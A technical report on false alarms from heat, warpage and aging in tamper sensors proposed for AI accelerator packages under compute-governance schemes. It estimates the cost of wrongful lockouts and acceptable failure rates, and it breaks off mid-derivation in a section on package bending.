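# False alarms from heat, warpage and aging in tamper sensors on AI accelerator packages

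## What the sensors measure and how a false alarm arises

A tamper sensor is a circuit or structure whose reading changes when someone physically intrudes on the part it protects. Makers of cryptographic coprocessors, the chips that guard secret keys, have put such sensors in their enclosures for decades. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would add them to AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Accelerator packages run hot, bend as they heat, and age under heavy use, and these effects also change the reading. When one of them changes it enough, the result is a false alarm, which is a tamper decision when nobody has tampered.

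Governance proposals focus on chips because they are physical and only a few companies make them, while data and algorithms are easy to copy, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. But a rule enforced by a chip does little if the owner can open the package and disconnect the circuit that enforces it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An auxiliary "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, checks how the owner uses the chip and signs claims about that use. A secure enclosure surrounds both. If the enclosure's detection system registers tampering, it wipes the secret keys on both chips. Optionally, it can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently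 disable the AI chip. The detection system works separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which presumably means that nobody could call off a false alarm remotely either.

A tamper-evident design leaves a sign of intrusion for a later inspection but disables nothing. A tamper-responsive design acts at once, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how owners have used their chips, since tampering with many devices could not go unnoticed. Binding promises about future use require a response that disables the accelerator before an attacker gets around the rules. A false alarm from a tamper-evident seal leads to an inspection, while one from a tamper-responsive enclosure can leave the accelerator unusable. Petrie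 and Aarne include infrequent false positives among their 25 design goals but give no rate.

Little of this exists in hardware. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected that a consolidated research effort could show compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cited a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms, with no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power consumption to check workloads. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a hiring post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. The nearest products on sale are four devices from IBM and Private Machines with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Petrie and Aarne note that the devices' makers publish little about the protection inside,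 and that it would have to change to suit an accelerator's shape and heat. No public field record of tamper sensors on accelerators appears to exist, so the measurements below come from security enclosures, a microcontroller and a reconfigurable chip.

### The accelerator package

*2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package* (Yip, Tsai and colleagues at the chip designer MediaTek, 2023) describes a test package with most of the usual parts. An organic substrate at the bottom, 85 mm on a side, connects to the circuit board. Copper-pillar bumps 150 micrometres apart connect the substrate to two silicon interposers, which are thin slabs full of fine wiring. Each interposer carries a compute die of 27 by 18 mm and four stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Finer bumps, 40 micrometres apart, join the compute die and the HBM stacks to the interposer.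 Separate layers of epoxy underfill fill the gaps beneath the dies and beneath the interposers, and mold compound sits between the dies. A copper stiffener ring limits how much the package bends.

Other packages have a lid over the dies. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, 2023) shows both versions. In the lidded one, a film of thermal interface material fills the space between the dies and the lid and carries heat from one to the other. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a test package that TSMC showed at the packaging conference ECTC in 2026. The package shed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts through a lid and a conventional cold plate, and 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts without the lid. At high coolant flow, the thermal interface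 material limited the cooling in both cases.

These materials expand by very different amounts when heated. According to Yip and colleagues, silicon grows by about 4 parts per million per degree, the substrate by about 15 and the underfill beneath the interposer by about 20. Temperature changes therefore bend the package out of plane, an effect called warpage, and a sensor on or inside the package bends with it. Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the security boundary. One is between the chip face and the cooling pad, where the boundary must be very thin and conduct heat very well. The other is farther out, around both chip and cooler, where heat or coolant has to cross it. The outer boundary probably avoids some of the heat and bending, but it has fans, pipes and moving coolant nearby.

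### Four kinds of sensor

The simplest sensor is a conductive mesh, a long thin wire that runs back and forth over the protected area. A circuit measures the wire's resistance or checks only whether current still passes. A drill that severs the wire stops the current. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first generation of security enclosures worked this way. These enclosures needed batteries to keep monitoring with the power off, which shortened their life, and they were more sensitive to their environment.

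Capacitance is how much charge two conductors hold for a given voltage between them, and it depends on their shape, their spacing and the material in the gap. The enclosure that Garb and colleagues study has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 100 micrometres wide, separated by an insulating film. The circuit compares pairs of electrodes in one layer with single electrodes in the other and measures 128 capacitance differences in about 50 milliseconds. Small manufacturing variations make these values unique to each enclosure, forming a physically unclonable function (PUF) from which the system derives a key. A 300-micrometre drill destroys at least two electrodes and changes the values around them. The key exists only as a property of the intact enclosure, so this design needs no battery.

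A third approach detects tampering through changes in how well the package carries heat away from the die. In *Using Embedded Temperature Sensors to Detect Package Tampering*, Toulemont, Chancel and colleagues (2025) used a common microcontroller's built-in temperature sensor to measure how fast the die warmed in the first 300 milliseconds after power-up. Intact chips warmed by 1.4 to 3.1 °C per second. After a specialist firm opened the back of six packages, the rate was 1.8 to 5.3 times higher, because the opening had removed the metal that drew heat away. Opening the front made almost no difference. The microcontroller draws 145 milliwatts at rest, several thousand times less than an accelerator, so the method may work on accelerators, but the warming rates will differ.

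Sensors inside a die can also measure delay by recording how far a signal gets along a chain of logic elements before the clock ticks. Signals slow down when the supply voltage dips, so a delay sensor is in effect a fast voltmeter. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used circuits on one die to draw current at chosen frequencies while delay sensors on the same die recorded the ripple in the supply. The ripple depends on the impedance of the power network, which all the dies and the interposer share, so a physical alteration elsewhere in the package changes it. The device tested was an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable logic) with three logic dies and HBM in one package. Of the devices on which anyone has published a working tamper sensor, it is probably the most similar to an accelerator package. The attack was less realistic, because the team imitated interposer tampering by changing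 the number of links in use between two dies from 129 to 133. They report no tests across temperature or age.

### From a reading to a response

The path from measurement to alarm is easiest to follow for one of the capacitive enclosure's 128 values. At enrollment, the manufacturer measures the intact enclosure and records a reference. The circuit expresses the value on a scale from −10,000 to +10,000 points and subtracts the average of its electrode group. The system identifies which of the scale's 40 intervals of 500 points contains the value, and stores a small correction that moves the value to the middle of that interval. It then generates a random key, encodes it with an error-correcting code and stores the encoded key in a form that only the same set of intervals can unlock.

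In service, the circuit repeats the measurement and subtracts the group average again. This compensates for changes that affect the whole group equally, such as part of the effect of warming, but changes that affect one value more than its neighbours remain. Our value is now in the middle of its interval, 250 points from either edge, and measurement noise alone has a standard deviation of 129 points. If the noise follows a normal curve, the value lands in the wrong interval about one time in twenty. At that rate, noise alone produces six or seven wrong values out of 128, and a warmer enclosure adds more.

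The error-correcting code repairs such mistakes up to a limit. Within that limit, the system recovers the right key, decrypts the keys that depend on it, and continues operating. Beyond it, decryption fails, and the system raises the alarm and erases its secrets. The code's correction limit therefore determines the threshold, the deviation at which the system declares tampering, and nobody sets it in units of capacitance. Garb and colleagues call the consequence a "dilemma". A code strong enough to correct the errors caused by a hot day may also correct those caused by a drill, resulting in a missed detection, a real intrusion that the decision rule does not flag.

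The same conflict arises in designs with an explicit threshold. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that monitors how radio waves travel inside an enclosure. According to the paper, low thresholds cause needless shutdowns and even "completely bricked devices", while high ones cause missed attacks. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), the system raised no false alarms with the cooling fan off but missed 23.83% of intrusions. With the fan on, avoiding false alarms required a higher threshold, and many intrusions went undetected.

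Harmless changes to a chip's circuitry or cooling can also cause false alarms. Monfared and colleagues could distinguish two circuits on a far die that did the same job and differed only in their wiring, so an authorized reconfiguration would no longer match the enrolled signature. An accelerator's logic is mostly fixed, so maintenance is a more likely cause of a mismatch there. When Toulemont and colleagues pressed a 27 mm copper rod against the opened microcontrollers, heat escaped faster than from the original package, and nearly all of the microcontrollers gave readings below their permitted range. A technician who refits a cold plate or replaces the thermal interface material alters the same heat path and could presumably shift the reading too.

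Sometimes the decision rule counts the disturbance itself as tampering. Garb and colleagues cite the security policy of an HP Atalla security module, under which any temperature outside −20 to 100 °C generates a tamper event. A cooling failure that heated the module above 100 °C would set off the alarm even if every sensor worked as designed.

A rule's false-alarm rate also depends on how often the system applies it. Toulemont and colleagues accept any warming rate within three standard deviations of a chip's own average. If readings follow a normal curve, about 0.27% of those from an intact chip fall outside that range, or one power-up in 370. At one power-up a month, that is about 3,700 FIT (failures in time, or events per billion device-hours), which means more than 3,000 false alarms a year among 100,000 devices. This estimate may be too pessimistic. One intact chip, measured every 30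 seconds for five days, stayed inside its range throughout, although a normal curve would put nearly 40 readings outside it. However, five days of data from one chip is very little evidence about a large fleet.

### Shift, drift and breakage

False alarms have three physical origins. A reversible shift in the reading lasts only as long as its cause. Once the package cools and the fan stops, the reading returns to its earlier value. Measuring again later will often show that the shift was temporary, if the system has not already erased its keys.

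Drift is a slow, lasting change in the materials or circuits as the device is used. Eventually the enrolled reference no longer matches the intact device, and ordinary fluctuations that used to be harmless begin to cross the threshold. Enrolling a new reference would fix this, and Garb and colleagues' scheme allows it, for example after transport. But anyone who can authorize a new reference can also make a breached enclosure look intact, so re-enrollment must also be protected.

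The sensor can also break, and with a mesh this is the hardest case to recognize. The packaging industry already looks for wear with circuits much like a continuity mesh. Hu and colleagues ran test circuits called daisy chains through up to a hundred microbumps in a row, and through other vertical connections, then checked their resistance after heat, humidity and temperature cycling. A cracked joint anywhere in a chain would have raised the resistance or opened the circuit, but they found no significant change. In one of Yip and colleagues' early layouts, however, the underfill cracked at a corner of the interposer within 200 temperature cycles. Underfill cracks like this can spread into the substrate, and this one could also have broken a mesh wire crossing that corner.

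A wire snapped by fatigue and a wire cut by a drill both give an open circuit. The measurement is a single number that doesn't show what broke the wire or, in a simple mesh, where it broke. Comparing several wires helps somewhat, since a 300-micrometre drill breaks at least two neighbouring electrodes at once in the capacitive enclosure. But a crack can also cross neighbouring wires, and a careful attacker may cut only one. Looking inside would often reveal the cause, although Petrie and Aarne would prefer, for security reasons, an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed.

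## What a wrongful lockout costs an operator and how rare it must be

A lockout stops an accelerator from working, either permanently or until someone with authority restores it. Nobody has published the cost of a wrongful lockout, but most components of that cost have prices: new hardware, compute lost while the machine is down, work lost when a training job stops, spare machines, and the time spent finding out what happened.

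### The bill for one lockout

Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-center GPUs, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, so hardware costs must be estimated. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports a June 2026 estimate by analysts at the brokerage Bernstein for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. They put the rack at about $9.1 million and each Rubin GPU at about $55,000. High-bandwidth memory is listed separately at $1.09 million per rack, or about $15,000 per package, which brings a complete package to roughly $70,000. For the previous generation, IntuitionLabs cites a guide that puts a B200 at $30,000 to $50,000 and a server with eight of them at $400,000 to $500,000.

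The operator may have to replace the whole tray rather than just the package. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes an earlier rack, the GB300 NVL72, as 18 trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each. If the Rubin rack has the same layout, Bernstein's prices give about $335,000 for the processors and memory of one tray. Replacing the tray would then cost nearly five times as much as replacing the package, and the operator would remove three working accelerators along with the locked one. A workshop might recover them, unless a single security enclosure surrounds the whole tray. Hardware costs are also likely to rise. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that estimate for a later rack.

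Even when the package can be restored, its neighbours stand idle in the meantime, because a machine stops working when one of its components fails, as Wen, Markowitz and colleagues at Google explain in *HardwareDx* (2026). In late November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave implied rental prices of $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. An index that IntuitionLabs quotes for October had them at $5.93 and $6.71. At about $10 an hour per accelerator, a tray of four costs about $6,700 for each week out of service. An owner's costs are lower, at about $4 per accelerator-hour based on Bernstein's figures for depreciation and electricity. But an operator who has to rent a substitute pays the market price and may not find one, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent.

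Operators usually clear ordinary faults within hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, where servicing a failed node took 0.3 hours on average, although one incident lasted 23 hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a median downtime on a 504-GPU cluster of 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. A lockout that only a regulator or manufacturer can lift would presumably last longer. The estimates below assume one week, or four weeks if new hardware has to arrive, but both figures are guesses. Operators already rely on vendors for some repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing the vendor.

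The largest cost of a wrongful lockout can be the training job it stops. In synchronous training, all the accelerators exchange results at every step, so one missing package halts the rest. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the restart at Meta on up to 98,000 GPUs. The job first needs a replacement machine, which can take five minutes to obtain unless standbys are waiting. The communication software then reconnects every GPU, which takes about 200 seconds at this scale, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. Next the GPUs load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and the first training step takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds or so. The whole stall lasts up to ten minutes. Ten minutes across 100,000 accelerators is 16,700 accelerator-hours, or $167,000. The job must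 also repeat any work done since the last checkpoint, and every five minutes of repeated work costs another $83,000.

This cost depends on how the operator uses the fleet. Salpekar and colleagues also built a system that restarts only the affected replica, a group of several thousand GPUs with its own copy of the model. This cut the stall to three minutes, which cost about $50,000. A restart costs far less when the fleet is serving a finished model to users. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) counts 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster where each copy of a model typically ran on eight GPUs or fewer. The average restart wasted about half a GPU-hour, worth $5.

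Diagnosis is harder to price. At Google, a suspect machine goes offline for a battery of tests that takes many hours. If the machine fails, a technician replaces or reseats a part and the tests start again. According to Wen and colleagues, each machine has more than 100 replaceable units, any of which could be at fault. A tamper sensor that reports its alarm would save the operator most of this search, but if it silently erased keys, the package would look broken and technicians might replace several good parts before suspecting the sensor. Faults without a clear error message are already slow to find. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find GPUs that were computing wrong results, and Salpekar and colleagues report investigations of up to several days for faults of this kind. The table allows $5,000 per lockout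 for diagnosis and labour, which is another guess.

This section shows what one wrongful lockout costs when the package is part of a synchronous job on 100,000 accelerators, and what wrongful lockouts would cost the operator of a fleet that size in a year.

| | Recoverable lockout | Permanent, package replaced | Permanent, tray replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute stall of the job | $167,000 | $167,000 | $167,000 |
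| Tray out of service (1 or 4 weeks) | $7,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Diagnosis and labour | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| New hardware | none | $70,000 | $335,000 |
| Cost of one lockout | $179,000 | $269,000 | $534,000 |
| Fleet cost per year at 1 FIT | $0.16 million | $0.24 million | $0.47 million |
| Fleet cost per year at 100 FIT | $16 million | $24 million | $47 million |

The table omits spares because isolated lockouts need so few. At 100 FIT and one week per lockout, fewer than two trays would be out at any moment. Operators keep far more spares than that for other reasons. Lablup's cluster had three spare machines for 60 in use. In a simulation by Cui and colleagues, a month-long job on 800 GPUs needed 20% extra capacity if recovery took 40 minutes and 5% if it took five minutes.

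### What a fleet would pay

The last two rows of the table are calculated for a fleet of 100,000 packages, which accumulate 876 million device-hours in a year of continuous running. At a rate of 1 FIT, or one event per billion device-hours, the fleet would have about 0.9 false lockouts a year, rising to about 88 at 100 FIT.

Bernstein's figures for depreciation over six years and for electricity put the cost of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators at about $3.6 billion a year. At 100 FIT, recoverable lockouts would add $16 million, or 0.4%, and permanent ones with a tray swap would add $47 million, or 1.3%. At 1 FIT, either kind would add a negligible amount. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% from the whole flexHEG system, perhaps 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level support. Permanent lockouts at 100 FIT would therefore use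 up most or all of the typical allowance, leaving little or nothing for sensors and guarantee processors.

The stall accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cost of a recoverable lockout, so a fleet that serves models or runs many small jobs would pay closer to $12,000 per event, or about $1 million a year at 100 FIT. A permanent lockout is expensive even when no job stalls. At 3,700 FIT, the possibly pessimistic estimate for Toulemont and colleagues' power-up check, replacing a package each time would cost about $330 million a year, or 9% of the cost of the fleet.

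### Comparison with ordinary failures

Accelerators already fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained a language model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and high-bandwidth memory another 72. Over 21.2 million GPU-hours, those 220 interruptions amount to about 10,400 FIT, and all 419 to nearly 20,000 FIT. Six were categorized as "GPU thermal interface + sensor", which is about 280 FIT, nearly three times the 100 FIT in the example.

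Most later figures are of the same order, though they vary with what each operator counts. Lablup recorded ten GPU failures with error codes in 55 days on its 504 GPUs, or about 15,000 FIT, based on very few events. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 12,000 FIT for all causes. They also estimate one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which would be 33,000 FIT, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures. Cui and colleagues count every serious GPU error as a failure and get one per node every 67 hours. At about four GPUs per node, that is between three and four million FIT, but most of the errors that affected jobs were memory access errors, which faulty user code can also cause.

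Against an existing interruption rate of 10,000 FIT, a sensor with 100 FIT of false lockouts would add one interruption for every hundred that happen anyway. The job loses the same ten minutes whichever fault stops it. This suggests that the cost of stalls doesn't limit the acceptable rate of false lockouts, at least for recoverable ones.

The comparison is less favourable for permanent lockouts, because most ordinary interruptions leave the hardware usable. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on 128 second-hand V100 GPUs that served language models for a year. There were 58 incidents, but the operators replaced only one GPU. That works out to about 900 FIT, although a single event is a poor basis for a rate. Relative to that figure, permanent lockouts at 100 FIT would add roughly 11% to the number of GPUs replaced.

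Ordinary failures also need little human attention. The Llama 3 team had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in 54 days. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 99 failures in a more recent training run, 89 of which software resolved without help. Software cannot resolve a lockout designed to need outside authorization. At Llama 3's rate per GPU, a fleet of 100,000 would need manual help about 124 times a year. False lockouts at 100 FIT would add 88 cases a year, an increase of around 70%.

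Ordinary failure rates fall as engineers learn what breaks. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU compute and high-bandwidth memory together caused failures at about 3,600 FIT, roughly a third of the Llama 3 figure. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of AMD's MI350X accelerators at Meta has more than halved from its peak. If the rate of false lockouts stayed fixed, they would make up a growing share of the remaining failures. A new sensor's false-alarm rate may also fall with experience, but the first fleet to use it would then have the highest rate.

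### When many packages lock at once

All of these figures are for isolated lockouts. Heat and power disturbances reach many packages at once, which changes the cost far more than the choice between 10 and 100 FIT does.

The Llama 3 team noticed that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed the GPUs. When tens of thousands of GPUs started or stopped work together, the data center's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts. Both effects could shift temperature- or voltage-sensitive sensors across a whole fleet. Cui and colleagues count eight system-wide outages on Delta in 855 days, one after a tornado disturbed the power supply. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that facility or environmental faults made up 13% of maintenance tickets in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Heat may also affect some parts of a room more than others.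 *SSH-Net* (2026) finds that on Titan, an older supercomputer, GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet survived less well than those in the bottom cage. Software can also cause faults across many machines. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug switched solid-state drives into read-only mode, and a faulty update to an alarm threshold could similarly disrupt accelerators.

The harm from a mass lockout depends on how much spare capacity the operator has. Suppose the fleet of 100,000 packages has 25,000 trays and keeps 5% of them spare. If ordinary failures occupy 0.5%, roughly the share of time that Delta's nodes were unavailable, 1,125 spare trays are left. Each locked package takes its whole tray out of service, so if lockouts are scattered at random, about 1,150 of them, little more than 1% of the fleet, use up these spares. If 2,000 packages lock, nearly 7,800 packages are out of service and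 the training job can no longer run at full size.

If the job then waits a week for the packages to return, the idle fleet costs $168 million, more than ten years of isolated recoverable lockouts would cost at 100 FIT. The operator could instead restart a smaller job on the remaining trays, which would lose about 8% of the fleet's capacity, or $13 million over the week. Restarting one replica at a time wouldn't help much, because scattered lockouts would hit every replica. The operator would have to regroup the healthy trays first.

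Restoration can also become a bottleneck if someone has to authorize and check each package. At 20 packages a day, restoring 1,000 locked packages takes 50 days. The average tray would then wait 25 days, and the lost compute would be worth about $24 million, compared with $7 million for a one-week wait.

An average rate doesn't show this. An event that locks 2,000 packages once in 20 years adds an average of 100 lockouts a year, or about 114 FIT. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the whole fleet locks adds the same amount. If that fleet-wide lockout were permanent, its expected cost would be $7 million a year in packages. Although that average looks bearable, the operator would actually lose either nothing or $7 billion of hardware that it might be unable to replace for a long time. Few operators would accept that risk for a security feature, whatever the average, and the estimate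 leaves out the loss of trust in the scheme that required the sensors.

### Choosing a target rate

A single FIT figure is therefore not enough. The operator or regulator needs a limit for isolated recoverable lockouts, a stricter one for permanent lockouts, and a separate limit on how often many packages may lock at the same time.

The limit for isolated lockouts starts with money. Let N be the number of packages, C the cost of one lockout and B the amount the operator will accept losing to false alarms each year. The highest acceptable rate is then

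FIT = B × 10⁹ ÷ (N × 8,760 × C).

Suppose the operator of the example fleet allows 0.1% of the fleet's annual cost, or $3.6 million, for wrongful lockouts, leaving most of Petrie and Aarne's 1–2% for the rest of the system. The formula gives 23 FIT if all lockouts are recoverable and 8 FIT if each one results in the loss of a tray. If both kinds can occur, the $3.6 million must cover both.

The number of cases that staff and the restoring authority can handle sets another limit. If they can handle one a month, the limit for this fleet is 14 FIT per package, which is tighter than the financial limit for recoverable lockouts. The handling limit gets stricter in proportion to fleet size, so a million packages under the same authority could have only 1.4 FIT. The financial cost per package stays the same if the operator splits a larger fleet into jobs of constant size. It rises if the operator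 runs one job across the whole fleet, because a fleet ten times as big has ten times as many stalls, each idling ten times as many accelerators. A small operator can tolerate a much higher rate. With 504 accelerators, even 100 FIT would mean about one false lockout every two years.

For simultaneous lockouts, the operator works out how many packages can lock before the spares run out, about 1,150 in the example, and decides how often it could accept that. The simulator in *AIReSim* (2026) calculates the spares a cluster needs at a given failure rate and recovery time, and could help with the first step. The limit should be stated in events per fleet per year. Even one such event in a century averages 13 FIT, nearly the whole 14 FIT allowance for isolated lockouts, so a combined figure would make it unclear which problem the designers have to fix.

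Permanent disablement needs the strictest limit on mass events because the hardware cannot be recovered. If the chance of losing every package in the fleet were one in 100,000 a year, the expected cost would be $70,000 a year. No practical test could confirm a probability that small, so the operator would have to rely on a design in which one disturbance cannot permanently disable many packages, for instance by making the first response to any alarm recoverable. If the security requirements rule that out, a low FIT figure for isolated alarms does not make the fleet safe to operate.

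## How heat, bending and moisture shift the readings

A tamper sensor can stay within a limit of 10 or 20 FIT only if ordinary conditions almost never push its reading past the threshold. Engineers list those conditions in a mission profile, which gives the temperatures, load swings, humidity and operating hours they expect over a part's life. No mission profile for a tamper sensor on an accelerator appears to be public, but recent work on power, cooling and packaging supplies most of the numbers.

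### The mission profile

With good cooling, GPU temperatures stay fairly mild under steady load. In *ClusterBench* (2026), 384 water-cooled H100 GPUs doing heavy matrix multiplication had a median temperature of 53 °C, give or take 2 °C. Older A100s in an air-cooled cluster got hot enough that they had to slow down. The permitted temperatures are higher, at 125 °C for logic but often only 85 °C for memory (Chip Scale Review, 2026).

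An accelerator's heat output rises and falls repeatedly during training. In production data from *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), all the GPUs in a job compute at close to full power, then exchange results at close to idle power. Each cycle takes from one second to tens of seconds. For an H100, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses a maximum of 700 W, about 100 W at idle and one iteration every 1 to 10 seconds. At that rate, an accelerator in continuous training goes through roughly 9,000 to 86,000 swings a day. The drop in power can take only milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026).

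These figures are for power, so we have to estimate the temperature swing. Suppose the coolant is at 30 °C and the GPU runs at 53 °C when it draws 700 W. At 100 W it would settle about 3 °C above the coolant, so a long enough pause cools the die by 20 °C. A silicon die of 8 cm², 0.75 mm thick, stores only about 1 joule per degree, so it cools by the first 5 °C in around 10 milliseconds. The cold plate, lid and substrate store far more heat and take seconds or minutes to cool. A sensor on the die probably goes through thousands of swings of several degrees each day, while the temperature of the package's outer surface varies much less.

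Operators have begun to smooth the power draw because its swings threaten the electricity grid, but only some of their methods also keep the package's temperature steady. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, report on 83,000 GB200 GPUs at Meta, each with a power limit of 1,020 W. Software fills the pauses in training with dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. This removed the training pulses from the cluster's power draw and reduced performance by less than 3%, and it should also keep the dies warm. Jensen and colleagues instead put filters and energy storage in the rack, so the grid supplies a steady load but the GPU still heats and cools.

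Faults cause larger drops in power. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) shows a 40 MW cluster's power draw falling at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault, fast enough to reach zero in a fifth of a second. Dummy calculations that run alongside a job may well stop when the job crashes. Restarting a very large job can take ten minutes, long enough for every package running it to cool to near the coolant temperature and then warm up again.

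Slower changes also affect many packages together. When the load on a piece of power equipment at Meta approaches 97% of its limit, software lowers the power limit of the GPUs in every rack that equipment feeds. In a test by Ardestani and colleagues, a one-minute surge left GPUs capped for another six minutes. The same data center has no liquid supply from the building, so each rack of 36 GPUs depends on two neighbouring racks that cool its liquid with air. A fault in one of those cooling racks would warm dozens of packages at once.

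Loss of coolant is the fastest way to overheat a single package. If the flow stops, a GPU drawing 1,020 W under half a kilogram of copper warms by about 5 °C per second, so it would go from 53 to 85 °C in six seconds unless it cut its own power. Cooling faults may become more varied as cooling moves into the silicon. Ahmad and colleagues report that Microsoft ran coolant through channels etched into a GPU and recorded nine possible clogs in about 4,370 observations over six months. Most of these probably occurred early, since the rate fell over time.

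Before installation, the package is shipped and stored without power, and it takes on the temperature and humidity of trucks, aircraft and warehouses. The estimates below assume a range of −20 to 60 °C for this stage, which is a guess.

### Why the package bends, and why the bend reverses

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging Limits Come Into Focus*, Mike Kelly of the packaging company Amkor describes silicon, which expands little when heated, on an organic substrate that expands much more as "the worst of all worlds".

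The package first bends during assembly. Solder solidifies and underfill hardens while the package is hot, so the package is nearly flat at about that temperature. As it cools, the substrate shrinks nearly four times as much as the silicon. Because the two are bonded and can't slide past each other, the package bends into a shallow dome with the silicon on top. If the package is heated above the joining temperature, the substrate expands more than the silicon and the package bends the other way, into a bowl.

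Yip and colleagues measured an 85 mm package with eight memory stacks. It was convex by 198 micrometres at 25 °C and concave by 153 micrometres at 250 °C, which is near the temperature used to solder a package to its board. A second version, with blank silicon in place of four of the stacks, was convex by 250 micrometres and concave by 173 micrometres at the same temperatures. If warpage changes linearly with temperature, both versions would be flat at 150 to 160 °C.

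An accelerator in service never gets that hot, so the reversal matters for assembly but not for false alarms in the field. Heating from 25 to 105 °C does matter in the field, because it flattens the package. On the same straight lines, the bow shrinks by 125 to 150 micrometres, leaving 73 micrometres in the version with eight stacks and 100 in the other. In cold storage at −20 °C, the bow would grow to roughly 270 and 330 micrometres respectively, so the package may be most bent before it is first switched on.

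The straight line is only a rough guide. According to Hamed Gholami Derami of the materials company Brewer Science, also quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, each polymer in the stack softens sharply and starts to expand faster above its glass transition temperature. The curvature also varies across the package. In *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package*, Jung, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured a 72 mm package at 25, 125 and 260 °C. The silicon set the curvature at the centre, while farther out the lid pulled the substrate back the other way. A sensor trace that crosses the edge of the silicon passes through both regions.

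Lids and stiffener rings considerably change how much a package bends. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues, describes two 91 mm packages built at TSMC. The package with a lid bent by 65 micrometres at room temperature and about 150 at 240 °C. The other had a ring and stayed within 200 micrometres at room temperature and 120 at 240 °C, but it also carried more working dies, so the ring alone may not explain the difference. A 2023 IEEE roadmap allows packages with solder balls 1.0 mm apart to bow by 100 micrometres in one direction and 160 in the other in 2026. Bows of 100 to 200 micrometres are thus normal in working parts.

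Package makers won't always minimise warpage for a sensor's sake. Jung and colleagues stopped their underfill from cracking by changing the underfill and the lid adhesive, but the package then warped more. Larger packages also tend to warp more. *Warpage Evaluation in Embedded Bridge Package for Advanced Package Solutions* (Wudjud, Lo and colleagues, 2025) lists this among their main problems, and Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warpage in a 240 mm test package that Intel exhibited in 2026. However, packages may not grow as quickly as planned. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that manufacturing concerns led Nvidia to drop a four-die part.

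### A copper trace under heat and bending

Heat shifts the reading of a resistive mesh far more than bending does. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree, so warming a trace from 25 to 105 °C raises its resistance by about 31%.

To estimate the effect of bending, take a package with a bow h of 0.2 mm across a length L of 80 mm, close to what Yip and colleagues measured at room temperature. The other dimensions are illustrative. The radius of the curve is

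R = L² ÷ 8h = 80² ÷ (8 × 0.2) = 4,000 mm, or 4 metres.

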